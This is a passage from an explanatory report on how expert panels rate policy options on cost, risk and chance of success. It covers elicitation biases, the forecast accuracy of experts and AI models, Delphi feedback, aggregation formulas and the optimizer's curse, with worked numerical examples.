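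Pharmaceutical companies have a similar problem when they ask experts how well a new drug will work. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) describes the use of structured elicitation for more than 30 studies at GlaxoSmithKline. When data were scarce, experts sometimes gave the effect they wanted to see rather than the one they believed in. Many of them belonged to the project team or were doctors whose patients needed a new treatment. The paper reports the company's experience rather than an experiment, so it does not show how often experts did this or how large the errors were.

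Some of the optimism Dallow and colleagues saw came from the method rather than from the experts' hopes. The standard method represents each expert's beliefs as a curve with a single peak. Some experts thought a drug might have almost no effect but was very unlikely to do harm. A curve centred near zero would have given too much probability to harm, so these experts tended to push the whole curve towards benefit. A curve with two peaks, one near zero and the other at a useful effect, often represented their beliefs better.

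### Cognitive and motivational causes

Ratings may be correlated for cognitive or motivational reasons, and the remedy depends on which. An expert who has just given an option a safety score of 4 may anchor on that number when scoring its cost, even if the expert doesn't care whether anyone adopts the option. This would be a cognitive bias, and changing the order of the questions could reduce it. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt classify the influence of affect and desirability as motivational, although *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* treats desirability bias as cognitive.

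To reduce motivational biases, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend using several experts with different points of view and offering them hypothetical bets. An expert who thinks a policy is equally likely to cost more or less than 40 million euros should be equally happy to bet on either side of that figure for the same prize. In practice, most experts strongly prefer one side, but the interviewer can usually persuade them to change the estimate until they have no preference.

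Motivational biases can also make experts too pessimistic. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt note that analysts of environmental risks often make deliberately cautious estimates, which overstate the danger. If a panel overstates the harm from doing nothing, a new policy will look more valuable than it is.

### Good options may be good at everything

An option may get similar scores on every criterion because it does about equally well on all of them. A rule that adds one question to a form firms already complete is likely to be cheap, safe and easy to carry out, while a complicated licensing scheme may do worse on all three. The criteria may also overlap. If "risk" includes the risk that the policy fails, the scores for risk and chance of success partly measure the same thing.

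The expected pattern also depends on how the organiser chose the options. If the organiser has already dropped proposals that were expensive, dangerous and unlikely to work, any expensive option still on the list will be safer or more likely to work than the ones dropped. Experts should then report more trade-offs, and it would be more suspicious if they rated every option as good on all three measures or bad on all three.

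Comparing experts' ratings of a single option, as Finucane and colleagues did with students, rules out the option's real merits as an explanation for correlated ratings of risk, cost and success. The ratings may still be correlated because some experts imagine a better version of a vaguely described policy than others do. Some experts may give high scores to everything, which the organiser can correct for by subtracting each expert's average score. Experts may also have a good reason to judge an option similarly on all three, since someone who believes that the regulator is competent will expect it to run a scheme cheaply, avoid harmful mistakes and get results.

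### Separating the criteria

The most direct way to measure a halo effect is to have different experts rate each criterion. An organiser could randomly divide a panel of 40 into four groups of ten. One group would rate every option on risk, cost and chance of success, and the other three would each rate every option on one of these. Suppose that, across the options, the average scores for cost and success have a correlation of 0.8 when the same experts give both, but 0.3 when different experts do. A halo effect is the likely reason for the gap, because the options are the same and each average comes from ten people.

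This test needs a long list of options. With only eight, a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. The test also cannot detect a halo effect that all the groups share. If a whole profession admires a policy, each group may rate it favourably. Recruiting outsiders, such as accountants to judge cost, would help, but the organiser could no longer tell whether a gap came from separating the criteria or from the change of profession.

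An easier approach is to have each expert rate all the options on cost, then all of them on risk, and so on. Experts then compare options on one quality at a time, without their other scores for each option in front of them. But the Australian students also rated every item on one quality before the other, with the items in a new random order, and their ratings of risk and benefit were still linked. No group rated both qualities of each item together, so the experiment cannot show whether separating the ratings weakened the link.

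Organisers can also ask for a written reason for each score. If an expert justifies a good cost score by describing how badly the country needs the policy, the organiser can ask the question again. A relevant reason is some evidence that the score is sound, but people can decide on a score first and find reasons afterwards. To check for this, someone who has not seen the scores could rate the option from the written reasons alone. If the expert's scores are consistently higher than the reader's, the reasons may not fully explain them.

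## How well do experts predict what policies cost and whether they work?

Even when experts carefully judge an option's cost and chance of success separately, they can be wrong about both. Researchers have tested experts mainly by collecting their forecasts of trials before the results came out and by comparing old cost estimates with actual costs. Experts can often tell more effective measures from less effective ones, but they tend to overestimate the effects. In three sets of trials of nudges (small changes such as a reminder or a reworded letter), their average forecasts were between two and 15 times the measured effect. Experts have both overestimated and underestimated costs. Energy technologies became cheap faster than experts predicted, while railways and roads cost more than planners estimated.

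### Forecasts of effort in a dull task

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) tested how well academics could predict workers' effort on a deliberately boring task. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. The researchers assigned them to 18 treatments, which offered different payments, donations to charity or psychological motivators such as a comparison with other workers. They showed 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists, the results of three treatments and asked them to predict the average score in the other 15.

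The average of the academics' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and missed by 94 points on average, about 5% of a typical score. Individual academics missed by an average of 169 points. Full professors were no more accurate than assistant professors, and having written a paper on the topic of a treatment did not improve accuracy.

The academics' largest collective error was more than 200 points, on a treatment with very low pay. They seem to have relied too heavily on "crowding out", the theory that a tiny payment can make people work less hard than no payment. They also overestimated the effect of making people wait for their money. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, calculates that delaying payment by two weeks reduced the average score by 25 points, whereas economists had predicted a fall of 71.

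### Gym visits, flu vaccines and government nudges

Trials of real programmes are closer to policy. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2021) assigned about 61,000 members of an American gym chain either to one of 53 four-week programmes of messages and rewards or to a control group that received nothing. In 2022, Milkman and colleagues published a trial of 22 text messages that encouraged Walmart pharmacy customers to get a flu vaccine. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) collected 126 trials by two large American nudge units, which test such measures for government agencies, and had behavioural scientists predict the results of 14 of them. Bowen compared forecasts with results in all three projects.

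| Trials | Forecasters | Average predicted gain | Average measured gain | Measured gain as a share of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym programmes | 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies | 2.5 visits a week | About 0.17 visits a week | 7% |
| Flu vaccine messages | 24 professors and graduate students | 4.5 people per 100 | 2.1 people per 100 | 47% |
| Government nudges | 237 behavioural scientists | 4.98 percentage points | 1.61 percentage points | 32% |

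The gym forecasts were far too optimistic. People in the control group went 1.48 times a week, so an extra 2.5 visits would have nearly tripled their attendance. Public health academics and members of the public made similarly large errors, according to *Megastudy scepticism* (Collins, 2022).

Bowen also scored a forecaster who always predicts no effect. This forecaster had a lower average squared error than the scientists in all three projects, at 0.03 versus 6.02 for the gym programmes, 4.8 versus 64.2 for the flu messages and 7.5 versus 54.6 for the government nudges. Bowen's scores are for individual forecasts, which contain a lot of noise. Averaging a panel's forecasts can reduce that noise, but the average squared error of the panel's mean forecast cannot be smaller than the square of its average bias. This minimum is 5.4 for the gym programmes (2.32²), 5.8 for the flu messages (2.41²)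 and 11.4 for the nudges (3.37²). Predicting no effect would therefore have beaten even the panel averages, though only narrowly for the flu messages.

This result is less damning than it sounds, because a forecast of zero effect for everything doesn't help in choosing between options, and the gym and flu programmes did have some effect. Bowen also points out that researchers tend to run trials when the answer is not obvious, so these results were probably harder to predict than most.

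The published accounts disagree about some of the experts. Collins writes that the scientists who designed the flu messages underestimated the benefit by about a quarter, while Bowen writes that scientists overestimated it by more than double. A few very high forecasts could explain the gap, because they would raise the average without changing the typical scientist's prediction. The large squared errors suggest there were some. Collins also reports that DellaVigna and Linos found no overestimation among people who worked in nudge units, but Bowen instead grouped forecasters by experience and found that even those who had run more than five trials overestimated the effect by 2.2 percentage points. Novices overestimated it by about 3.6 points, though the difference between the groups could be chance.

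### Correcting for optimism

A larger body of evidence comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of their own studies. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which had received 53,298 forecasts, and had results for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger. Academics were more accurate than other people, although experts in a study's field were no more accurate than other academics. People who were more confident in their forecasts made larger errors.

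If forecasts are too high but in roughly the right order, an organiser can shrink them. Based on the government nudges, the organiser would multiply every forecast by about 0.32, so a predicted gain of ten percentage points would become 3.2. The options would stay in the same order, but some may no longer be worth their cost. The right multiplier is hard to choose because it varies between fields. The same calculation gives 0.47 for the flu messages and 0.07 for the gym programmes, so a correction from one field could be badly wrong in another.

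Forecasters may not lower their predictions when they see evidence that a measure doesn't work. Marginal Revolution's *Follow the science?* (2023) cites an experiment in which students, academics and policy practitioners predicted the results of a field trial. Telling some of them that a pilot had found no effect made no clear difference to their forecasts, which were too optimistic. People who called themselves experts in the area were especially resistant to this information.

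### Forecasts by AI models

AI models can now make the same kind of forecast. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The effects implied by the simulated answers had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, making them at least as accurate as human forecasts.

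Survey experiments measure what people say after reading something, but a policy has to change what they do. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave newer AI models economists' registered plans for a wide range of trials and asked them to predict the effects. To keep the models from reproducing answers from their training data, Vivalt used results published after each model's knowledge cutoff. The full sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

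Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations, a unit based on how much an outcome normally varies between people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from the 21 most recent papers, with a median error of 0.053. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The model therefore passed a test that the behavioural scientists had failed, although on different trials. No human experts answered Vivalt's questions, so the results don't show how much better than them the model would do.

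The sample is also skewed towards predictable studies. Vivalt could only use plans detailed enough to turn into precise questions, and models tended to do better on studies with longer descriptions. Of the 39 papers that passed the first selection, 37 had randomised designs. The other two evaluated bans on phones in schools and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits, which are much closer to what a policy panel usually rates. Two papers are too few to show whether the models predict the effects of laws as well as they predict the results of trials.

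### Technologies got cheaper and projects got dearer

*Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (Meng et al., 2021) compares energy costs observed in 2019 with experts' past forecasts and with forecasts from simple models that extend past trends, either over time or as production grows. The models' middle estimates were closer to the observed costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges contained more of those costs. But both sets of forecasts underestimated progress for almost every technology.

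Unexpected growth in production may explain much of this error. Under Wright's law, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 20, three doublings reduce the cost to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of its starting level, and six reduce it to 26%. An expert who understood the engineering perfectly but expected three doublings instead of six would predict nearly twice the actual cost. The number of doublings depends heavily on subsidies and other policies, which engineers have no special ability to foresee.

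Energy modellers greatly underestimated how fast solar power would get cheaper. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, collected 2,905 projections from energy models of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The actual fall was about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implies a total fall of 23%, and the actual rate implies 80%. The projections came from modelling teams rather than from surveys or interviews asking experts for their estimates, but the modellers were also experts who had to choose their assumptions.

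Large construction projects, by contrast, usually cost more than estimated. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, 2002) compared the final costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates made when the decision to build was taken. Almost nine in ten cost more than planned. The average overrun after inflation was 28%, with averages of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years.

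Flyvbjerg and his co-authors concluded that ordinary mistakes could not explain such a consistent pattern, and that promoters understated costs to get their projects approved. Some critics reply that the scope of a project often changes after the decision to build, so the final cost is for something different from what the planners priced. Choosing the project with the lowest estimate can also lead to overruns, even when planners are honest. Suppose ten projects would each cost 100 million euros, and the estimates for them are unbiased but vary with a standard deviation of 20 million. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 69 million on average, so a government that always builds the project that looks cheapest will overrun by about 45%. The same error, known as the winner's curse, can affect the option that a panel rates highest.

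The closest evidence on policies themselves comes from *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), in which Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared official estimates for 28 regulations with later assessments. The estimates of total cost were too high for 14 regulations and too low for only three. For rules from the two main American agencies in the sample, estimates of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, were too high about as often as they were too low. Total costs were lower than expected largely because the rules had achieved less than expected, so the benefits may have been overestimated too.

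The record doesn't support a single rule for correcting cost ratings. A policy that relies on mass-produced equipment may cost less than a panel expects, while one that needs a large custom-built computer system may, like a railway, cost more. If a policy needs both, it makes sense to ask the panel to rate the cost of each separately.

### What a 90% range should contain

A range can protect a decision-maker from a wrong best estimate only if it is wide enough. A well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges contain the true answer nine times in ten. In tests, people's 90% ranges typically contain the true answer half the time or less, according to *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*.

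If an expert's 90% ranges contain the true answer only half the time, they would need to be about 2.4 times as wide. This assumes that the expert's errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the best estimate. In that distribution, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side, while a 50% range extends only 0.674, and 1.645 / 0.674 = 2.4. If the expert said that a policy would cost between 80 and 120 million euros, the corrected range would be about 51 to 149 million. For a construction project, most of the extra width belongs at the upper end, because costs can double but cannot fall below zero.

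People are overconfident partly because they give ranges of about the same width whatever level of certainty the organiser requests. These ranges are far too narrow when the organiser asks for 90% certainty, but less so at 50%. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* therefore suggests letting experts choose a range first and then state how sure they are that it contains the answer.

AI models do better in Vivalt's tests. The 80% ranges from five of the six models contained between 75% and 83% of the results, and those from the oldest contained 65%. The models also gave wider ranges for the effects they predicted less accurately, so the width of a range can help people decide which policies to test before adopting them.

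### Starting from the record of similar projects

Reference class forecasting tries to correct both optimism and overly narrow ranges by starting with what happened to similar projects. It builds on work by Kahneman and Tversky, who argued that planners focus on the details of their own case and neglect the results of similar ones. The forecaster chooses a group of past projects (the reference class), measures how far each one's final cost differed from its estimate, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly.

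*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes an early use of the method on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The planners expected a basic cost of £255 million and added an allowance for surprises, for a total of about £320 million. But half of comparable rail projects had overrun their basic estimates by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. If the tram followed the same pattern, it had an even chance of costing more than £357 million (255 × 1.40) and a one in five chance of costing more than £400 million (255 × 1.57).

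Forecasters using this method don't have to foresee what will go wrong, because the past overruns already include strikes, design changes and bad ground. But someone has to decide which past projects are similar enough to use. A licensing scheme for a new technology could be compared with drug approval, pilot licences or the regulation of nuclear plants, and each would suggest a different cost and chance of success. An advocate can choose the comparison that makes the policy look best. Planners who know that officials will add 40% can also lower their first estimate to compensate.

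Even a good reference class leaves a lot of uncertainty about effects. Vivalt used an earlier collection of 635 evaluations of development programmes to test how well past trials predict the next one. At least three papers covered each of 47 combinations of programme and outcome, such as the effect of cash payments on school enrolment. Predicting one paper's result from all the others gave an average error of 0.17 standard deviations. GPT-6 Astra's average error was smaller, at 0.098, but on a different set of trials.

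A policy without precedent may have no reference class, or only a few cases that somebody selected because they were famous successes or failures. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, suggest three possible sources of an expert's advantage: private information, an understanding of causes, and general skill at forecasting. Private information and forecasting skill help mainly when the past is a guide to the future. When there is little relevant history, experts have to rely on their understanding of causes, and their judgment is weakest when the causes are also poorly understood.

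### Which judgments have earned trust?

Experts have been better at ranking options than at estimating the size of their effects when the options are very different. In the key-pressing experiment, one person's ranking typically had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The ranking based on the academics' average forecasts reached 0.83, but the one based on online workers' average forecasts reached 0.95, so ranking the treatments did not require expertise. The academics were better at predicting the actual scores, which many of the online workers guessed too low.

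Rankings of similar options deserve much less trust. Neither experts nor the public could predict which gym programmes would work best. Collins argues that this test was unfair, because each programme had only about 1,000 participants and most of the measured differences could have been due to chance. If half the variation in the measured effects were sampling error, even perfect forecasts of the true effects would have an expected correlation of only about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with the results. Each forecaster also saw only three programmes, so few could compare similar ones. For example, forecasters as a group preferred a reward of 725 points worth $0.52 to one of 300 points worth $1.08, perhaps because they judged the points rather than the money.

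The flu trial was a fairer test, since it was much larger and forecasters predicted results for all 22 messages. Forecasts by the scientists who designed the messages did not correlate with the results. Laypeople's forecasts had a correlation of 0.6, but laypeople also failed to identify the best message. A panel may therefore be useful for choosing between a payment and a reminder but of little use for choosing between two reminders.

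Familiar measures are easier to predict than new ones because somebody has already tried them, not because experts feel comfortable with the subject. Few policy designers get the regular feedback that helps weather forecasters improve. Broad social changes are also hard to predict. In the two tournaments described in *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, social scientists predicted trends such as political polarisation and life satisfaction. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public, although scientists with expertise in the subject did better than the others.

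Nearly all the evidence on forecasts of policy effects comes from messages, small payments and other measures that researchers can assign to individuals at random. Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, acknowledge that large trials suit these measures better than laws, and that many of the most effective policies, such as carbon taxes and treaties, may be impossible to test this way. Experts might predict the effects of a ban more accurately than those of a reminder, because a ban's effects could be larger and more obvious. They might also do worse, because companies and courts can respond to a ban in ways nobody has seen before.

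An organiser can still use existing experience by dividing a new policy into parts. Suppose a government is considering the first ban on a particular chemical. The panel can estimate inspection costs from existing inspectorates and compliance rates from earlier bans. Its members can see those figures before answering, just as the academics saw three results before predicting the rest. If no earlier case shows what manufacturers will use instead, the panel should give that estimate a much wider range, and a small trial or a phased introduction may be more useful than another round of ratings.

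## What do discussion, averaging and ranking do to the ratings?

After experts rate a list of options, the organiser may let them see each other's answers and revise their own, and then has to combine the answers into a score or a ranking. Both steps can change the result even if nobody learns anything new about the options. In a 2025 survey on AI research, only two of 76 areas scored higher for importance than controlling access to AI models, but that area ranked 44th because the ranking also depended on a second score. The top option's score is also likely to be too high, even if every rating is unbiased.

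### Learning from the panel or following it

Feedback between the rounds of a Delphi study can spread information. An expert who doubts that a ban would work may change their mind after reading about a country where one did. But the feedback also shows what most of the panel thinks, and some experts may move towards the majority just because it is the majority. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, a 2016 review by Jens Winkler and Roger Moser, calls this the bandwagon effect. It also discusses the opposite error, belief perseverance, in which experts keep their first answer despite good evidence against it.

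Experts' answers can converge whether they are learning or just following the majority. A simple model of following is

revised answer = first answer + w × (panel average − first answer)

where w is how far each expert moves, from 0 for not at all to 1 for all the way. Suppose four experts put a policy's chance of success at 20%, 30%, 70% and 80%, and w is 0.5. Their revised answers are 35%, 40%, 60% and 65%. The range has halved, but the average is still 50%, so the panel as a whole is no more accurate than before. A Delphi study that measures consensus by how close the answers are would nevertheless report progress.

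Stephen Campbell and colleagues (1999), in *The effect of panel membership and feedback on ratings*, tested how feedback influences ratings in a randomised trial. Health care managers and family doctors in the United Kingdom rated 240 possible indicators of the quality of primary care by post. After the first round, the researchers assigned equal numbers of managers and doctors to see either the ratings of the whole sample or only those of their own profession. Managers gave significantly higher ratings than doctors overall. In the second round, the other profession influenced people who had seen everyone's ratings.

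The trial shows that an organiser can change a panel's final ratings by choosing whose answers to show it. It does not show which feedback gave better ratings, because the indicators had no known true scores. Macefield and colleagues (2013), in *Core outcome set development*, found a smaller effect. Average scores differed little between randomised feedback groups, although health professionals who saw patients' ratings tended to move towards them.

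Pooled feedback can also hide disagreement between groups. Suppose 30 managers give an indicator an average of 7 and ten doctors give it 5. The overall average is 6.5, so each doctor appears to be an outlier, even though the doctors as a group rate it lower. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing which outcomes medical trials should measure, warns that when ratings are pooled, the final list depends on how many people from each group took part. Showing each group's ratings separately would reveal the disagreement, and including reasons would give experts something to learn from.

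### Two ways to organise a discussion

Hanea and colleagues describe two established procedures for panels that discuss their answers. Both start with private estimates, so that a dominant member cannot influence everyone's first answer. The first procedure, IDEA, has the four steps in its name:

1. Investigate: the experts clarify what each question means, study the evidence, and privately give a low, a high and a best estimate, with reasons.
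2. Discuss: they see one another's estimates and debate the evidence with the help of a facilitator, who encourages them to consider how they might be wrong. They do not have to agree.
3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, either with equal weights or with more weight for experts who did well on seed questions.

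In the second procedure, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts also make private judgments before a facilitated discussion, but the group then tries to agree on a single probability distribution. The facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so experts can accept the group's distribution without giving up their own views. If they can't agree, recent versions of SHELF use an average.

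According to Hanea and colleagues, experiments with IDEA show that discussion can improve individual estimates and usually improves the group's. Experts tended to stay close to their first answers unless they heard good reasons to change them, which is some evidence against a strong bandwagon effect. There is much less evidence for SHELF. In one study, a group of three experts gave a better joint estimate than any of its members had given alone. Hanea and colleagues knew of no experiment large enough to show which procedure works better.

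The effect of discussion is easier to see in IDEA than in SHELF, because the organiser can compare each expert's answers before and after it, while SHELF ends with only a group answer. Discussion makes the experts' errors less independent, which reduces the benefit of averaging. *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) recommends collecting beliefs individually when assessing health technologies, but accepts that group discussion may be necessary where experts are scarce.

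Both procedures are for questions of fact, such as what an inspection scheme would cost, rather than for judging whether the scheme is desirable.

### Panels with the same average

The organiser can summarise a set of scores by its mean, its median (the middle score) or the share of experts who agree. Each summary can make very different panels look alike. The table shows four invented panels, each with ten experts who rate a policy from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as agreement that the policy is worth adopting.

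| Panel | Scores | Mean | Median | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Ten 3s | 3.0 | 3 | 0% |
| Divided | Five 1s, five 5s | 3.0 | 3 | 50% |
| In favour, with mild doubts | Six 4s, four 3s | 3.6 | 4 | 60% |
| In favour, with strong opposition | Six 4s, four 1s | 2.8 | 4 | 60% |

The mean and median are the same for the indifferent panel and the divided one. The share of experts who agree differs between those two panels, but it is the same whether the other experts have mild doubts or are strongly opposed. A chart of how many experts gave each score would show all four patterns and take up hardly more space than an average.

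If a single number is necessary, the best choice depends on its use. Suppose four experts expect a scheme to cost 10 million euros and a fifth expects 100 million. The median is 10 million and the mean is 28 million. If the fifth expert has misread the question, the median is the better estimate. If all five are equally likely to be right, a government that pays for many such schemes should budget 28 million for each.

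Some organisers combine a summary of the ratings with a check for disagreement, as the RAND/UCLA panels did. Campbell, Cantrill and Roberts used a similar rule in *Prescribing indicators for UK general practice* to decide which indicators of doctors' prescribing were valid. This kind of rule rejects options that divide the panel, but a decision-maker may still want to know which ones they were.

### Importance multiplied by tractability

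Ranking options on several criteria adds another choice, the formula. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers which technical work on AI reliability and security deserved funding. They invited 515 people, mainly authors of important papers in each area, and 53 responded. The respondents chose the fields they knew and rated areas within them from 1 to 5 on two criteria:

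- Importance was agreement that solving an area's main problems, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability was agreement that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages and called the result a promise score. The table lists seven of the 76 ranked areas, with the number of ratings in brackets.

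| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
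| 6 | Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 44 | Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |

If O'Brien and colleagues had added the scores instead of multiplying them, the same five areas would lead the list and access control would rise only to joint 36th. Including tractability mattered much more, since access control was joint third on importance alone. Its low tractability score means only that experts doubted $10 million would achieve much in two years. A government with $1 billion would need to ask what that larger sum could achieve. O'Brien and colleagues recognised this and put access control first on a separate list of areas that may need larger, longer programmes.

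Access control and verifiable architectures have the same promise score for different reasons. The experts broadly saw access control as important but hard to advance with the money on offer. They were deeply divided on verifiable architectures, with variances of 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability, the widest overall disagreement the survey reported. The invented divided panel, which is as split as a panel can be, has a variance of 4.

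Only three experts rated the importance of forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area. If one of them had ticked "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have fallen to sixth. Areas with only three or four ratings of importance took four of the top five places and all of the bottom four. Chance alone tends to produce this pattern, because small samples give more extreme averages, but some of these areas may really be the best and worst.

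O'Brien and colleagues left out another 29 areas because two or fewer experts had rated them on one of the criteria. These included every area under fairness, privacy, accountability and ethics. A reader of the ranking could easily mistake their absence for a judgment by experts that these subjects are unimportant.

### How weights changed a package of AI policies

Organisers can also rank whole packages of policies. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues looked for packages to reduce three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested 16 to 31 measures for each harm. The researchers scored each package as

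score = a × harm reduction − b × total cost + c × average public support

where a, b and c are the weights. They put the three components on a common scale before weighting them.

The components came from different sources. For harm reduction, a language model rewrote short stories about a harm as if the package were in force, and a model then rated how much less severe and widespread the harm had become. In a test, its severity ratings correlated at 0.79 with people's average ratings. The four researchers rated costs themselves and agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.48). For public support, online participants rated their agreement with each measure and its priority.

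The 31 measures can be combined into more than two billion packages, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm to search them. It scores a set of random packages, combines parts of the better ones, makes a few random changes and repeats until the scores stop improving. The table shows the results for seven sets of weights, averaged over the three harms.

| Weights for harm reduction, cost and public support | Average number of measures | Average fall in severity, on a five-point scale |
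|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1.28 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 11 | 1.76 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 5 | 1.58 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 3 | 1.67 |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 7 | 1.73 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 2 | 1.19 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 2 | 1.42 |

The recommended package ranged from about one measure to about 11, depending on the weights. When cost had no weight, two-thirds of the runs included at least one measure that a researcher had judged legally or technically unworkable, such as making it illegal to use AI to misrepresent facts. Some measures were recommended under many weightings. For example, 69% of the final packages for political manipulation required technology companies to be open about how they collect and use data.

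Even with equal weights, the formula favours small packages because it adds up the costs of all the measures but averages their public support. A second measure always adds to the cost, but it raises average support only if it is more popular than the first. Barnett and colleagues averaged support so that the algorithm would not select every measure. Averaging the costs too would probably have produced larger packages with the same weights.

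Some of the variation came from the algorithm, which can settle on a good package without finding the best one. Repeated runs with the same weights often gave different results. The harm ratings are also hard to interpret, since packages of one or two measures reduced severity by 73% as much as packages of about 11. Perhaps the first measure accounts for most of this reduction, but the language model may also write a happier story whenever a policy is mentioned, however weak it is. Giving it an irrelevant policy would help to test this. Barnett and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and its packages as a starting point for deliberation.

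### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest rating creates an error of its own, which James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, named and analysed. Suppose each option's rating equals its true value plus a random error that averages zero. Let W be the option with the highest rating and B the option that is truly best. Then

average rating of W ≥ average rating of B = true value of B ≥ average true value of W

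The top-rated option's rating is at least as high as the truly best option's rating, which is correct on average because the errors average zero. The top-rated option's true value can't exceed the best option's true value. So on average, the top-rated option's rating is at least as high as its true value. It is strictly higher if errors can change which option wins, because options are more likely to win when errors raise their ratings.

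The overstatement is easiest to calculate when all the options are equally good. If individual experts' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 25 independent experts has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2. With ten options and normally distributed errors, the largest error averages 1.54 standard errors, so the winner's rating is too high by 1.54 × 0.2 = 0.31 points on average, and by more if there are more options. The same calculation applies to the example of ten building projects, in which the lowest cost estimate was about 31 million euros too low.

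| Number of equally good options | Average overstatement, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 |

The winner's rating is overstated less when some options are clearly better than others, but the overstatement shrinks more slowly as the gaps widen than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a 2007 correction, they recalculated the figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. With gaps of one standard error, the winner's rating is too high by 0.54 standard errors on average, rather than the 0.22 in the original paper. With gaps of two standard errors, it is too high by 0.21 rather than 0.05.

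The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the highest-rated option may still be the right choice, though it is a mistake to take its rating at face value. This matters when a decision-maker compares that option with one outside the list, such as doing nothing or a policy that another panel rated. It also affects searches by computer. Barnett and colleagues' algorithm compared many packages using a language model's imperfect ratings, so the packages it selected probably reduce harm by less than their scores imply.

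### Shrinking the ratings

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each rating with what the decision-maker would have expected before seeing it. In a simple version, the organiser moves every rating towards the average of all the options:

adjusted rating = m + k × (rating − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here m is the average rating of all the options, τ² is the variance of their true values, and σ² is the variance of the error in a rating (the square of its standard error). If the options differ a lot and the errors are small, k is close to 1 and the ratings hardly change. If the differences are mostly error, k is close to 0.

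The organiser can estimate τ² by subtracting σ² from the variance of the ratings across options. If ten options are equally good and the standard error is 0.2, the ratings will have a variance of about 0.04, all of it error, so τ² and k are about 0 and the winner loses its false advantage of 0.31 points. If the ratings have a variance of 0.10, then τ² is 0.06 and k is 0.6, so an option rated 0.5 points above average ends up 0.3 points above it.

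When every option has the same standard error, shrinking lowers the winner's score but does not change the order. The order can change if some options have fewer ratings than others. In the AI survey, the 76 areas' average importance scores have a mean of 3.82 and a variance of about 0.43. Suppose individual experts' ratings of an area have a variance of 1, which is between the survey's figures for the areas of strongest and weakest consensus. Then error accounts for about 0.18 of the 0.43, which leaves a τ² of 0.25.

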